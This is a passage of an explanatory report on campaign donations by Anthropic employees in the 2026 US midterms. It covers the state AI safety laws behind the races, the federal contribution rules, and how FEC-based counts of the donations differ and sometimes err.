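# Campaign donations by Anthropic employees in the 2026 US midterm elections

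## The May 2026 report and the dispute over AI law behind it

In late May 2026, the newsletter Transformer published *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, which reported that employees of the AI company Anthropic were giving unusually large sums of their own money directly to candidates for the US Congress. It drew on donor records from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces federal campaign finance law. By the end of March 2026, those records showed more than $880,000 in donations from people who listed Anthropic as their employer. The two candidates who received the most were Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, and Scott Wiener, a California state senator. Each had written a state AI safety law and was running for the House of Representatives.

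Until then, coverage of AI money in the election had mostly been about super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. By Transformer's count, AI-related super PACs had put $25 million into races, more than 25 times what Anthropic's employees had given to campaigns. The employees gave "hard money", which goes directly to a candidate's campaign in legally limited amounts and which the campaign controls. Transformer argued that this control makes hard money more useful to a candidate than its size suggests, and that the gifts could help decide some races. It made this forecast in May, nearly a month before Bores's primary.

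Transformer disclosed a stake in the subject. Its main donor is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, some of whose employees also gave to Bores and Wiener. The counts come from public filings, though, so anyone can check them. Transformer had already built an online tracker of political giving by AI companies and their staff. It corrected the article on 29 May and 1 June, but neither correction changed the donation totals.

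### Two companies and an election

Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude, and its larger rival OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was OpenAI's vice president of research in 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. The companies compete for investors, staff and customers, and in June 2026 both were planning to sell shares to the public. They also disagree about regulation, and Anthropic has called for more of it. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the technology critic Molly White said that their political antagonism mirrors their commercial competition. If she is right, the argument over safety is partly an argument over market position, and Anthropic's critics have a reason to see its employees' donations as serving its commercial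 interests.

The midterm election of 3 November 2026 fell halfway through President Donald Trump's second term. Voters chose the whole House and about a third of the Senate. Republicans held both chambers before the election, and Democrats needed a net gain of three seats to take the House and four to take the Senate, according to PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026). Democrats won both, as Miller (2026) reported in *Balance of power latest*. AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, but Nichols (2026), in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, cited polling in which half of Americans feared that AI would put someone they know out of work.

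The election mattered to people who work on AI because Congress had passed no general AI law, and the members elected in November would decide whether to write one.

### The California and New York laws

Meanwhile, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025 alone, according to figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures in ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*. The two measures that made Wiener and Bores known outside their states deal with frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and the most serious harms they might cause.

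California's law came first. Wiener wrote SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they apply national and international standards and industry best practice. The law also sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers, and allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It covers "catastrophic" risks, which the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* describes as a model killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

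SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have made companies liable if their models caused serious harm. Technology companies fought it, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024, saying it overreached. He then commissioned an expert report, whose recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers shaped the new bill. SB 53 is therefore much milder than SB 1047, and mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing about the risks.

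New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, followed on 19 December 2025. Bores, who became known for the act, sponsored it with state senator Andrew Gounardes. The version legislators first passed required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model and provide them to the authorities, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a counter-proposal that was nearly word for word SB 53, Wiener's California law. The final text used SB 53 as its base, with a handful of changes to strengthen it, City & State New York (2025) reported.

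For the sponsors, the additions are still worth having. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, enforces the law and can issue rules. Fines for repeat violations rise to $3 million, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). CIO Dive reported that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), Bores called the signing a victory in "what will soon be a national fight".

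### One federal rulebook or many state ones

The national fight had begun months before. Under a doctrine called preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. The dispute behind most of the AI money in the 2026 elections is over whether Congress should preempt state AI laws and what it should put in their place.

Supporters of preemption tried twice in 2025 to get it through Congress. The House passed a version of the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's budget package, that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supported the moratorium, but the Senate dropped it after opposition from both parties, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*. In December the White House and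 Republican leaders pushed to add a pause on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but that also failed, according to Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025).

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It instructs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatens states with the loss of some federal broadband funding, and directs two presidential advisers to draft a national framework for Congress to pass. The draft must leave in place state laws on child safety, most data centre matters, and the state's own purchase and use of AI. None of these exceptions covers a law like SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which Hochul signed eight days after the order.

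An executive order cannot override state laws, as the failed bills would have done. The law firm Pillsbury points out that this order does not amend, repeal or suspend any state law, and that a state statute stands until the state changes it, a court strikes it down or a federal law preempts it. Six months after the order, states were passing more AI rules, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). People who wanted to remove the state laws permanently, or to make sure they stayed, therefore needed Congress to act.

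Supporters of a single federal rulebook argue that a company offering one product across the country should not have to satisfy fifty legislatures. They usually also cite competition with China. Trump argued, in a remark that ASIS International quoted, that a patchwork of state regimes would let China catch up easily. Opponents' simplest argument is that states have no federal rulebook to defer to. Newsom's office presented SB 53 as filling a gap that Washington had left, and as a model for the nation. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, likewise thought that other states might copy the law if Congress did not preempt it first.

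Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to the idea of a national standard, though the two sides' slogans suggest a wider disagreement. They differ over how much the standard should require of developers and whether states must stop regulating AI before it exists.

A June 2026 draft bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, shows what a bargain might look like. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and, in exchange, bar states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. On its face, that wording covers both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group objected that the plan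 did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In June, Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Michigan Public that little effort was going into writing federal standards before the midterms. By mid-September, Congress still had no consensus and Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

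No plausible election result could have settled the matter. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so either party would have to bargain with the other, and the president can veto the result. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute after the Democrats' victory, Londono (2026) took the veto as a reason to expect, and to welcome, a law that regulated AI lightly. Smith thought that the patchwork of state laws would outlast the midterms but that a federal standard had become possible. Voters could, however, change who did the bargaining. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics, said in June that super PAC spending helps to shape who takes part when Congress writes a law. The same applies to gifts to candidates, though White doubted that one junior member such as Bores would have much effect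 on the eventual legislation.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks of super PACs fought over these seats. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million. It wants a national approach to AI rules and opposes policies that, in its view, stifle innovation or help China take the lead in AI. Most of its money comes from Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. Other backers include the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. It supports Democrats through its arm Think Big and Republicans through another arm, American Mission.

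Leading the Future is modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The two share a funder, Andreessen Horowitz, and a strategist, Josh Vlasto. In 2024 Fairshake helped to unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who was sceptical of crypto, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. White thought that the AI super PACs on both sides were largely sending a message to other candidates who might take a position on regulation. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported a similar view from Bores, who said the money Leading the Future spent against him would deter other lawmakers from trying to rein in the industry.

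On the other side of the dispute, Public First backs candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards, using Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Much of what the Public First super PAC raised in the second quarter of 2026 came from Anthropic executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The network's nonprofit, Public First Action, opposes federal moves to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. It does not disclose its donors, according to a news article on Rep. Lieu's office website. But Anthropic has announced its own corporate donations, which Anthropic (2026) says cannot be used to influence elections.

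Reporters often described the dispute as a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic. That description does not distinguish a company's money from that of its executives or investors. It also leaves out the donations Transformer had counted, which individual employees gave to candidates' own campaign accounts, not to either network. FEC records list those donations under each donor's name.

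## The rules for an employee's gift to a campaign

Federal law lets one person give a candidate $3,500 per election, and it counts the primary and the general election separately. An Anthropic engineer could therefore give $7,000 in January 2026 to a House candidate who faces a June primary, with $3,500 for each election. The FEC raised the limit from $3,300 for the 2025–26 cycle, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). A runoff or special election has its own limit, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits*. Donated goods or services count towards the limit at their normal price.

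The limit applies to each candidate, and the engineer may support as many candidates as she can afford. The Supreme Court struck down an overall cap on one person's federal donations in 2014, in one of a line of rulings described in OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026). She could therefore give $7,000 to each of twenty candidates, or $140,000 in all.

### Primary money and general-election money

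The engineer can designate half of the gift for the primary and half for the general election by writing this on the cheque, enclosing a signed statement or signing a form that the campaign supplies. If she does not, the whole gift counts towards the candidate's next election. In January that is the primary, so $3,500 of her $7,000 would be over the limit. The campaign may assign the excess to the general election without asking her, but it must tell her within 60 days and offer her a refund, according to the FEC's *Redesignating and reattributing contributions* (2010).

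The campaign must account for the two halves separately. Under FEC rules, its cash on hand may never fall below the general-election money it has received, minus what it has already spent on the general election. In practice, the candidate can spend $3,500 of this engineer's money on the primary. A candidate who wins the primary may spend leftover primary money on the general election or use general-election money to pay off primary debts.

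A candidate who loses the primary does not get a separate contribution limit for the general election, because the law grants one only to candidates who take part in that election. According to the FEC's *General contributions after a primary loss*, the campaign then has 60 days to refund, redesignate or reattribute the second $3,500, which the employee gave for the general election. It may not use the money to repay debts from the primary.

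A refund is the simplest of these. Redesignation means the donor agrees in writing to apply the money to a different election. Our engineer has already given the maximum for the primary, so she cannot move the money there, but other destinations are sometimes available. In 2008 the FEC let a presidential candidate ask donors to redesignate general-election gifts to his Senate campaign. In advisory opinion *AO 2024-08* (2024), it let Bob Good, a Virginia congressman whose primary had gone to a recount, ask general-election donors to redesignate their gifts to his recount fund. Good had spent nearly all his primary money. Reattribution assigns part of a joint gift to another person, such as a spouse who shares the bank account. The spouse must have room under his own limit, and the gift must include his own money.

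Under these rules, any total compiled before a primary, such as Transformer's figures for Bores, may include money for the general election, which the candidate could not use to win the primary.

### What the public record shows

When a donor's gifts to a candidate pass $200 in a cycle, the campaign must itemise them in its reports to the FEC. Each entry gives the donor's name, address, occupation and employer, and the gift's amount and date. Transformer used the employer field to count donations by Anthropic's staff, although filings sometimes contain errors. The engineer's $7,000, the maximum gift, is far above the threshold, so it will appear in the reports.

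The FEC lists an individual's donations sent by cheque straight to a campaign only once they reach $200 in total, but it lists gifts of any size made through ActBlue, the online platform that most Democratic candidates use. Transformer told its readers about the $200 threshold without mentioning this exception. ActBlue is legally a conduit, which means it receives money that a donor has earmarked for a particular candidate and passes it on. The reporting rule for conduits has no minimum amount, as Baker explains in *Tony McDonald v. FEC challenges itemization of certain conduit contributions (25-153)* (2025). ActBlue confirms that it itemises every federal donation.

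A conduit must report the donor's occupation and employer only when the gift exceeds $200, according to the FEC's *Earmarked contributions* (2018). A $50 gift through ActBlue therefore appears under the donor's name but may not list Anthropic as the employer, so a count by employer can miss it. Transformer warned that its totals might slightly undercount small donors, and the $200 threshold is only part of the reason.

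The disclosure of small gifts is in dispute. In February 2025, a donor named Tony McDonald sued the FEC in federal court in Texas, arguing that publishing the names and addresses of people who give $200 or less through a conduit violates the First Amendment.

If the engineer gives through ActBlue, the gift is still her own donation, not one from a political action committee. It counts against her limit, and also against ActBlue's only if ActBlue influenced her choice of candidate. The gift appears in both ActBlue's filings and the campaign's, so anyone adding up donations from both has to count it only once.

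### Who may not give

Anthropic could not have made this gift itself. According to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute*, campaigns may not accept money from the treasuries of corporations, including nonprofit ones, or labour unions. But a company may set up a separate committee that collects voluntary donations from staff, as Anthropic did with AnthroPAC.

The company also may not reimburse the engineer for a donation, through a bonus or any other method, because the law prohibits gifts in another person's name. Under the same rule, a colleague who has already given the maximum may not hand the engineer $3,500 to pass on. The Congressional Research Service's *Political Campaign Contributions and Congress* notes that knowing and wilful violations of campaign finance law can bring criminal penalties. The engineer may donate from ordinary salary because that money belongs to the engineer.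 High pay at an AI company can therefore lawfully finance a great deal of political giving, provided that nobody pays it in return for the gifts.

Foreign nationals may not give to candidates in any federal, state or local election. The ban covers people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and it includes gifts to super PACs, according to the website PolicyRisk. An engineer with a green card may give $7,000, while a colleague on a temporary work visa may give nothing. Because AI companies recruit from all over the world, the share of a company's staff who donated would understate participation among those who were allowed to give.

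A separate ban applies to contributions from federal contractors. It starts when an agency asks for proposals or opens negotiations, whichever comes first, and lasts until the work is complete or the negotiations end, according to the FEC's *Federal government contractors* (2024). No corporation may give to candidates, but the contractor ban also bars gifts to super PACs, to which other corporations may give without limit.

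The contractor ban does not apply to the engineer, even if her employer sells software to the government. The company is the contractor, and the rules expressly allow its employees, officers and stockholders to give from their personal assets. If she personally signed a contract with a federal agency, for example as a consultant, she could no longer give, but her spouse still could.

The FEC could not enforce these rules at any point in the election year because it had only two commissioners and needs four to approve an enforcement action. Greenwood reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026) that vacancies had kept the agency from meeting for more than a year and a half. Its backlog had passed 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for bringing a case. The contribution limits remained law and donors' names still reached the public record,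 but the FEC was unlikely to act before election day against a campaign that broke the rules.

### Why a super PAC has no limit

The same engineer could give a super PAC any amount, whether $7,000 or $7 million. Courts have allowed different rules for gifts to candidates and super PACs because they distinguish a contribution, which gives money to a candidate, from an expenditure, which pays directly for advocacy. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that corporations, unions and others may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do so independently of candidates. A later decision, *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, let committees that only spend independently accept unlimited donations, according to FindLaw.

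The Supreme Court now allows restrictions on campaign money only to prevent corruption or its appearance, and it defines corruption as the exchange of a contribution for an official act. On that view, a large contribution to a candidate poses a risk of corruption that an independent advertisement does not. Critics of super PACs would reply that a candidate can be just as grateful for the advertisement.

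A group may spend unlimited money to support or oppose a candidate only if it works separately from the campaign. An independent expenditure is a communication that expressly calls for a candidate's election or defeat, and the group paying for it may not consult or cooperate with the candidate or act at the candidate's request. The candidate's staff therefore cannot ask a friendly super PAC to change its script or move its advertisements to another week.

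Transformer calls super PAC money "soft", but the term used to refer more narrowly to money that national parties raised outside the federal limits, often from corporations and unions, until Congress banned the practice in 2002. Super PACs came later. They can raise unlimited money, but it is not unregulated as soft money was, because they must report their donors and spending to the FEC.

On 30 June 2026, in the middle of the campaign, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its candidates, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) notes that the limits on individuals' gifts did not change. But candidates could now benefit from a large new source of coordinated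 money. The engineer could give a national party committee up to $44,300 a year, although any part she earmarked for a candidate would count towards her $3,500 limit. Coordinated party spending concerns general elections, so the ruling did little for candidates in contested primaries, where gifts from individuals remained the main source of money a campaign could control.

### The price of television time

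Candidates also pay less for advertising. In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, a broadcaster may charge a candidate no more than the "lowest unit charge", which is the price its best commercial customer pays for an advertisement of the same class and length at the same time of day. This limit applies only to advertisements that candidates themselves sponsor and pay for, according to the *Fact Sheet* (2022) from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting.

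Outside groups pay market rates. In 2015 Fortune reported that super PACs might be paying triple the candidates' rate, and quoted an analyst who thought the multiple could reach ten as the election approached. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put the 2026 difference at "multiple times", without an exact figure.

In 2026 the two parties fought over who else should get the discount. In March the FCC (2026) issued a notice extending it to advertisements that parties coordinate with candidates and to joint fundraising committees that candidates have authorised. Four Democratic candidates sued, including Sherrod Brown, who was running for the Senate again. In August they won by two votes to one in the Fourth Circuit's *Brown v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026). The Supreme Court suspended that ruling on 4 September on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the FCC had read the law correctly,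 according to Lerman Senter's *Lowest Unit Charge Applies to Political Parties and Committees* (2026). Roll Call's *Political ad rates case frozen through midterms* (2026) reported that a second order on 14 October kept the case frozen until after the election.

The FCC's notice does not mention super PACs, although Axios described the rule as covering them. The notice denies the discount on airtime even to parties when they spend independently. The Campaign Legal Center's *Supreme Court Amicus Brief* (2026) argued that super PACs could in effect get the lower rate through the joint fundraising committees. If so, candidates' price advantage was smaller in autumn 2026 than in earlier elections. The spring primaries came before most of this litigation, and a super PAC buying its own airtime had no right to the discount at any point in the year.

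The advantage also does not extend to social media, podcasts or streamed video, and it does not lower the cost of leaflets or canvassers. A House campaign in an expensive television market might buy little broadcast time even at the lowest rate.

### Steinhauser's case for hard money

On the value of hard money, Transformer relied mainly on Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs and now runs an advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI. He argued that a campaign with its own money can choose its message, pay its staff and organise on the ground. An outside group may make a mistake that hurts the candidate it meant to help, and the candidate cannot prevent it. In his view, candidates therefore want a fully funded campaign first, and only then a few million dollars of friendly super PAC spending.

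The rules support his point about control, since a candidate who needs a field director has to pay for one with hard money. The discount on airtime also strengthens his case, although Transformer did not mention it.

Transformer added that super PACs spend much of their money on high salaries for their own employees. This point is weaker, because campaigns also pay staff and consultants, and Transformer gave no figures comparing the two.

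Steinhauser also thought that hard money might attract less hostile attention, but the rules don't ensure this. An opponent can search the FEC's records for a candidate's donors by employer, as Transformer did, and present a few hundred gifts from one company's staff as that company's influence. The candidate can't reply that the campaign had no control over the money, as they could if a super PAC had spent it.

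The main weakness of hard money is that it is difficult to raise in large amounts. Raising $1 million for a primary takes 286 people who each give the maximum of $3,500, while a single donor can give a super PAC that much at once. Cheaper airtime does not make up the difference. Even if each dollar from Anthropic's employees had bought three times as much television as a super PAC's dollar, the $25 million that Transformer counted from AI-related super PACs could still have bought about nine times as much as the employees' donations.

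That comparison covers the whole country, but a campaign's need for money is local. The first few hundred thousand dollars pay for an office, a staff and a candidate's first advertisements, which a super PAC cannot supply however much it spends. Steinhauser's argument is most persuasive for a candidate who does not yet have those things, and weaker once the campaign can pay for them.

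## How much employees gave, and how it is counted

Anthropic employees had given campaigns at least $880,000 in 302 donations by the end of March 2026. Transformer calculated that donors had given an average of more than $12,500 each. The median donor had given campaigns $6,500 in total. The median donation was $3,500, the maximum for one election.

Transformer did not report the number of donors, but dividing the $880,000 total by the $12,500 average gives about 70 people, who made roughly four gifts each. The average is almost twice the median because a few people gave far more than the rest. The three largest donors gave more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, which together make up about a third of the total. Without them, the average falls to just under $9,000.

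Because a donor can give each candidate at most $7,000, the largest donor must have supported at least 21 campaigns, the second at least 13 and the third at least eight. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's alignment science team until May, gave more than $24,000, well above the median but less than the top three donors.

Half of the donors gave $6,500 or less, which is below the maximum for a single candidate. Together, these 35 or so people gave at most about $230,000, roughly a quarter of the total. Most of the money came from the other 35 or so donors, so Transformer's own figures fit poorly with its description of the donations as a "groundswell" from rank-and-file employees.

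### From an employer's name to a company total

Every count of this kind relies on the employer each donor names. Transformer introduced its online tracker after the Texas primaries, in *What the first AI elections tell us*. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, a program collects new FEC filings every six hours. It groups variants of a company's name and traces gifts made through conduits such as ActBlue to the campaigns that received them. When a campaign amends a filing, the new version replaces the old one.

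The results depend on which employer donors and campaigns report. One person was listed as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of donations despite having left for Anthropic in 2024. If Transformer counted those donations under OpenAI, its total for OpenAI was about 6% too high and its total for Anthropic about 2% too low.

Job changes complicate the count even when every form is correct. One name appears in the tracker's lists for both Google and Anthropic, with different gifts under each, which would happen if the donor changed employers during the cycle. A company's total covers only the gifts people made while working there.

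Searching for donors who list Anthropic as their employer also misses their spouses' gifts, even when the money comes from a shared household. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Brown and his wife, an investor, both began giving to Republican causes in 2026. An employer search would find only his gifts.

The tracker can list one donor more than once. The Anthropic researcher Daniel Ziegler appears under that name with $240,000 to a super PAC, and as "Ziegler Daniel" with $550,000 to the same super PAC. The total is correct, but anyone ranking or counting donors from the list would treat him as two people. The tracker also splits a donor's gifts to one candidate into separate entries if the job title varies between filings, even by a capital letter.

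Counting the same gift twice is more serious because it inflates the total. In Transformer's list for Google, one researcher appears to have given a single candidate $14,000, twice the legal maximum, probably because the tracker counted the same gifts twice. He also seems to be listed under both a long and a short form of his first name, with $7,000 to a second candidate under each. If both are duplicates, they add $14,000 to Google's total of $274,451, an error of about 5%. The Anthropic list has no such case, since no employee exceeds $7,000 for any candidate even after the split entries are combined.

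The $200 threshold for itemising donors has little effect on the total given but could have a large effect on the number of donors. If another 100 Anthropic employees had each posted a $150 cheque to a campaign, none of them would appear in the records. Including them would raise the total by less than 2%, but it would raise the number of donors from about 70 to 170 and cut the average gift per donor by more than half. The dollar totals are therefore much more reliable than any figure for how many employees gave.

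Transformer's two corrections were about other matters. The article originally cited a post on the online forum LessWrong for the claim that donors could avoid tax by giving to campaigns. The post's author objected that it was about giving shares to certain nonprofits, which lets the donor avoid capital gains tax. Campaign gifts are not deductible, so a $7,000 donation costs the donor the full $7,000. The other correction described Ziegler as a super PAC's first donor rather than its creator, and noted that Leike had stepped back from his role.

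Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is a reason for caution about the article's enthusiasm for the donations, but the funding doesn't affect the sums in the FEC's records.

### Why later totals disagree

A version of Transformer's *Anthropic*, the tracker's list for the company, from after July 2026 gives a much larger figure of $5.29 million. This total combines employees' gifts to candidates and to political committees connected with AI. Seven candidates' campaigns received $780,162 in 255 gifts, and the other $4.5 million, about 85%, went to super PACs and AnthroPAC.

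The tracker's figure for candidates covers a later period than the one Transformer published in May, but is about $100,000 lower because it includes only campaigns connected with the fight over AI. The May article also counted gifts to other campaigns. Each of the three largest donors had given more than $52,000, but the most one person could give to the tracker's seven campaigns was $49,000, so all three must have supported candidates outside the tracker.

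At least a quarter of a million dollars of the $880,000 must have gone to recipients other than these seven campaigns. Bores and Wiener had received about $296,000 between them by the end of March, and the other five had received about $315,000 even by the tracker's later date.

The May total includes gifts from employees who might have supported the same candidates if they had worked in another industry, although Transformer's headline called the money "AI safety's". The tracker's $780,162 is a better measure of money connected with AI, but neither figure shows a particular donor's motives.

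The tracker lists about 67 donors when its entries are grouped by person. Roughly four-fifths of the $780,162 came from people who gave a candidate the $7,000 maximum. If those donors split their gifts evenly between the primary and the general election, about $320,000 was for the general election and did not help candidates win their primaries.

The San Francisco news site Mission Local made its own count in August, using filings for January 2025 to June 2026. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reported that 45 Anthropic employees had given Bores $254,000 and 34 had given Wiener about $200,000. The tracker's totals for the two are slightly higher, as expected, because they run to a later date. For the super PAC Public First, Mission Local found $1 million from Dario Amodei and $2.2 million from five other employees, which matches the tracker's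 $3.15 million.

A third count, in Molly White's newsletter Citation Needed, includes the same $3,154,900 in gifts to Public First but lists them under "Anthropic PBC", the company's legal name. Readers could easily mistake this for corporate money, but all of it came from individuals.

| Count | Period covered | Recipients | Total from employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, May article | To March 2026 | Campaigns, including those with no link to AI | More than $880,000 |
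| Transformer tracker | To after July 2026 | Seven campaigns in AI-related races | $780,162 |
| Transformer tracker | To after July 2026 | Super PACs and AnthroPAC | About $4.5 million |
| Mission Local | January 2025 to June 2026 | Bores and Wiener campaigns | About $454,000 |
| Citation Needed | To at least June 2026 | Public First super PAC | $3,154,900 |

The same confusion between a company and its people affects the figures for OpenAI, on a larger scale. Citation Needed's *Companies* puts political contributions from 18 AI companies at $199 million and attributes a quarter of that, about $50 million, to OpenAI. But the company has given nothing to super PACs or candidates, according to OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. The $50 million is almost certainly what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave to two super PAC networks. Mission Local also put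 the couple's donations to those networks at $50 million.

Transformer's tracker once had a similar fault. An older version of its *OpenAI* list showed $12.60 million in "employee donations to federal candidates", but $12.5 million of that was Brockman's gift to Leading the Future, which is a super PAC, not a candidate. The remaining $103,550 or so went to three campaigns.

### What the federal totals leave out

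A full count for the cycle was not yet available a month after the election. On 1 December, the fundraising figures in Transformer's *AnthroPAC* still ended on 14 October, 20 days before the vote. AnthroPAC had raised $403,937 by 14 October, about $44,000 more than the total for named employees in the tracker's Anthropic list. Unitemised small donations may explain part of the difference.

The tracker also omits federal gifts to committees with no particular link to AI. Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, according to Shultz, but the tracker's Anthropic list does not include it. The gift equals almost a third of the list's total for all seven campaigns.

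FEC data does not include gifts to candidates for state office. Shultz found in state records that Brown had also given $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. In Massachusetts, where legislators were considering AI safety rules, Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to state candidates and committees, as Beale (2026) reported in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*.

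Anthropic employees gave far more in California's race for governor. About a dozen of them gave roughly $470,000 to Xavier Becerra in the last weeks of the primary, according to a news summary on FeedBagel. That is an average of about $39,000 each, more than ten times the federal limit for one election. The total is more than half of what Transformer had counted for all federal campaigns by March. The federal figures are therefore a minimum for how much employees gave to politics overall.

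### Were the donations unusually large?

A total of $880,000 is not unusual for the employees of a technology company. Transformer acknowledged that Google and SpaceX employees gave candidates millions of dollars in 2024, but pointed out that those companies have many more employees and that the donations were less closely tied to the companies' own industry. The case for calling Anthropic employees' donations unusual therefore depends on the average amounts per donor and per employee.

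The closest comparison is OpenAI, whose employees made 162 donations totaling more than $300,000, according to Transformer's count. Anthropic's employees gave nearly three times as much because they made almost twice as many donations and gave more on average, about $2,900 per donation compared with $1,900. Many of OpenAI's largest donors also appeared to work on AI safety. These figures exclude AnthroPAC's money, which makes the comparison between the two workforces fairer because OpenAI has no employee-funded PAC.

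The difference in donation size nearly disappears among people who gave to the same candidate. In Mission Local's count, the 45 Anthropic employees who supported Bores gave an average of about $5,600, while 16 OpenAI employees gave him about $5,400 each. Wiener received an average of about $5,900 from Anthropic donors and $5,500 from the 17 at OpenAI. The averages are similar because donors at both companies gave close to the legal maximum, so one company's employees can give much more in total only if more of them donate or they support more candidates. Anthropic had nearly three times as many donors to Bores as OpenAI and twice as many to Wiener.

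The tracker shows that nearly 90 Google employees gave a total of $274,451 to ten campaigns. Anthropic had fewer donors, about 67, but they gave more each. The median Anthropic donor gave $10,500 in total, compared with $1,000 at Google, and the average Anthropic donor gave almost four times as much as the average Google donor. The Anthropic median is higher than the $6,500 in Transformer's article, which covered an earlier period and a wider set of campaigns.

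The gap is wider when donations are averaged over all employees, including those who gave nothing. Anthropic's staff gave the tracked campaigns 2.8 times as much as Google's did. If Google had ten times as many employees as Anthropic, a low estimate, Anthropic's donations per employee would be about 28 times as high. The exact multiple depends on headcounts, which changed during the cycle, but Anthropic's figure would be higher at any plausible headcount.

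Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, does work more like Anthropic's. Its employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races, according to Mission Local, but $250,000 of that came from one software engineer, who gave it to Public First. The tracker's Google list omits this gift. Without it, DeepMind employees gave about $70,000, less than a tenth of what Anthropic's employees gave to the tracked campaigns.

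Seventy Anthropic employees gave to a federal candidate, a small share of a workforce in the thousands, though some of their colleagues were foreign nationals who could not legally give. The company stood out because several dozen employees gave at or near the limit, often to three or more candidates.

These people also gave before Anthropic's shares traded publicly. The company listed in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They will then have far more to give. Gifts to any one candidate will still be capped, so their hard money can grow only if more of them donate or they support more campaigns. Donations to super PACs have no limit.

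## Which candidates received the money, and how donors settled on them

Most of the money Anthropic's employees gave in AI-related races went to three state legislators who had written AI bills: Alex Bores of New York, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Together they received $657,062, or 84% of the $780,162 in Transformer's tracker. The other four candidates in the tracker shared $123,100, and all seven are Democrats.

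| Candidate | Office sought | Gifts | Total | Donors of $1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | US House, New York | 80 | $263,000 | 47 |
| Scott Wiener | US House, California | 69 | $202,199 | 33 |
| Manny Rutinel | US House, Colorado | 68 | $191,863 | 35 |
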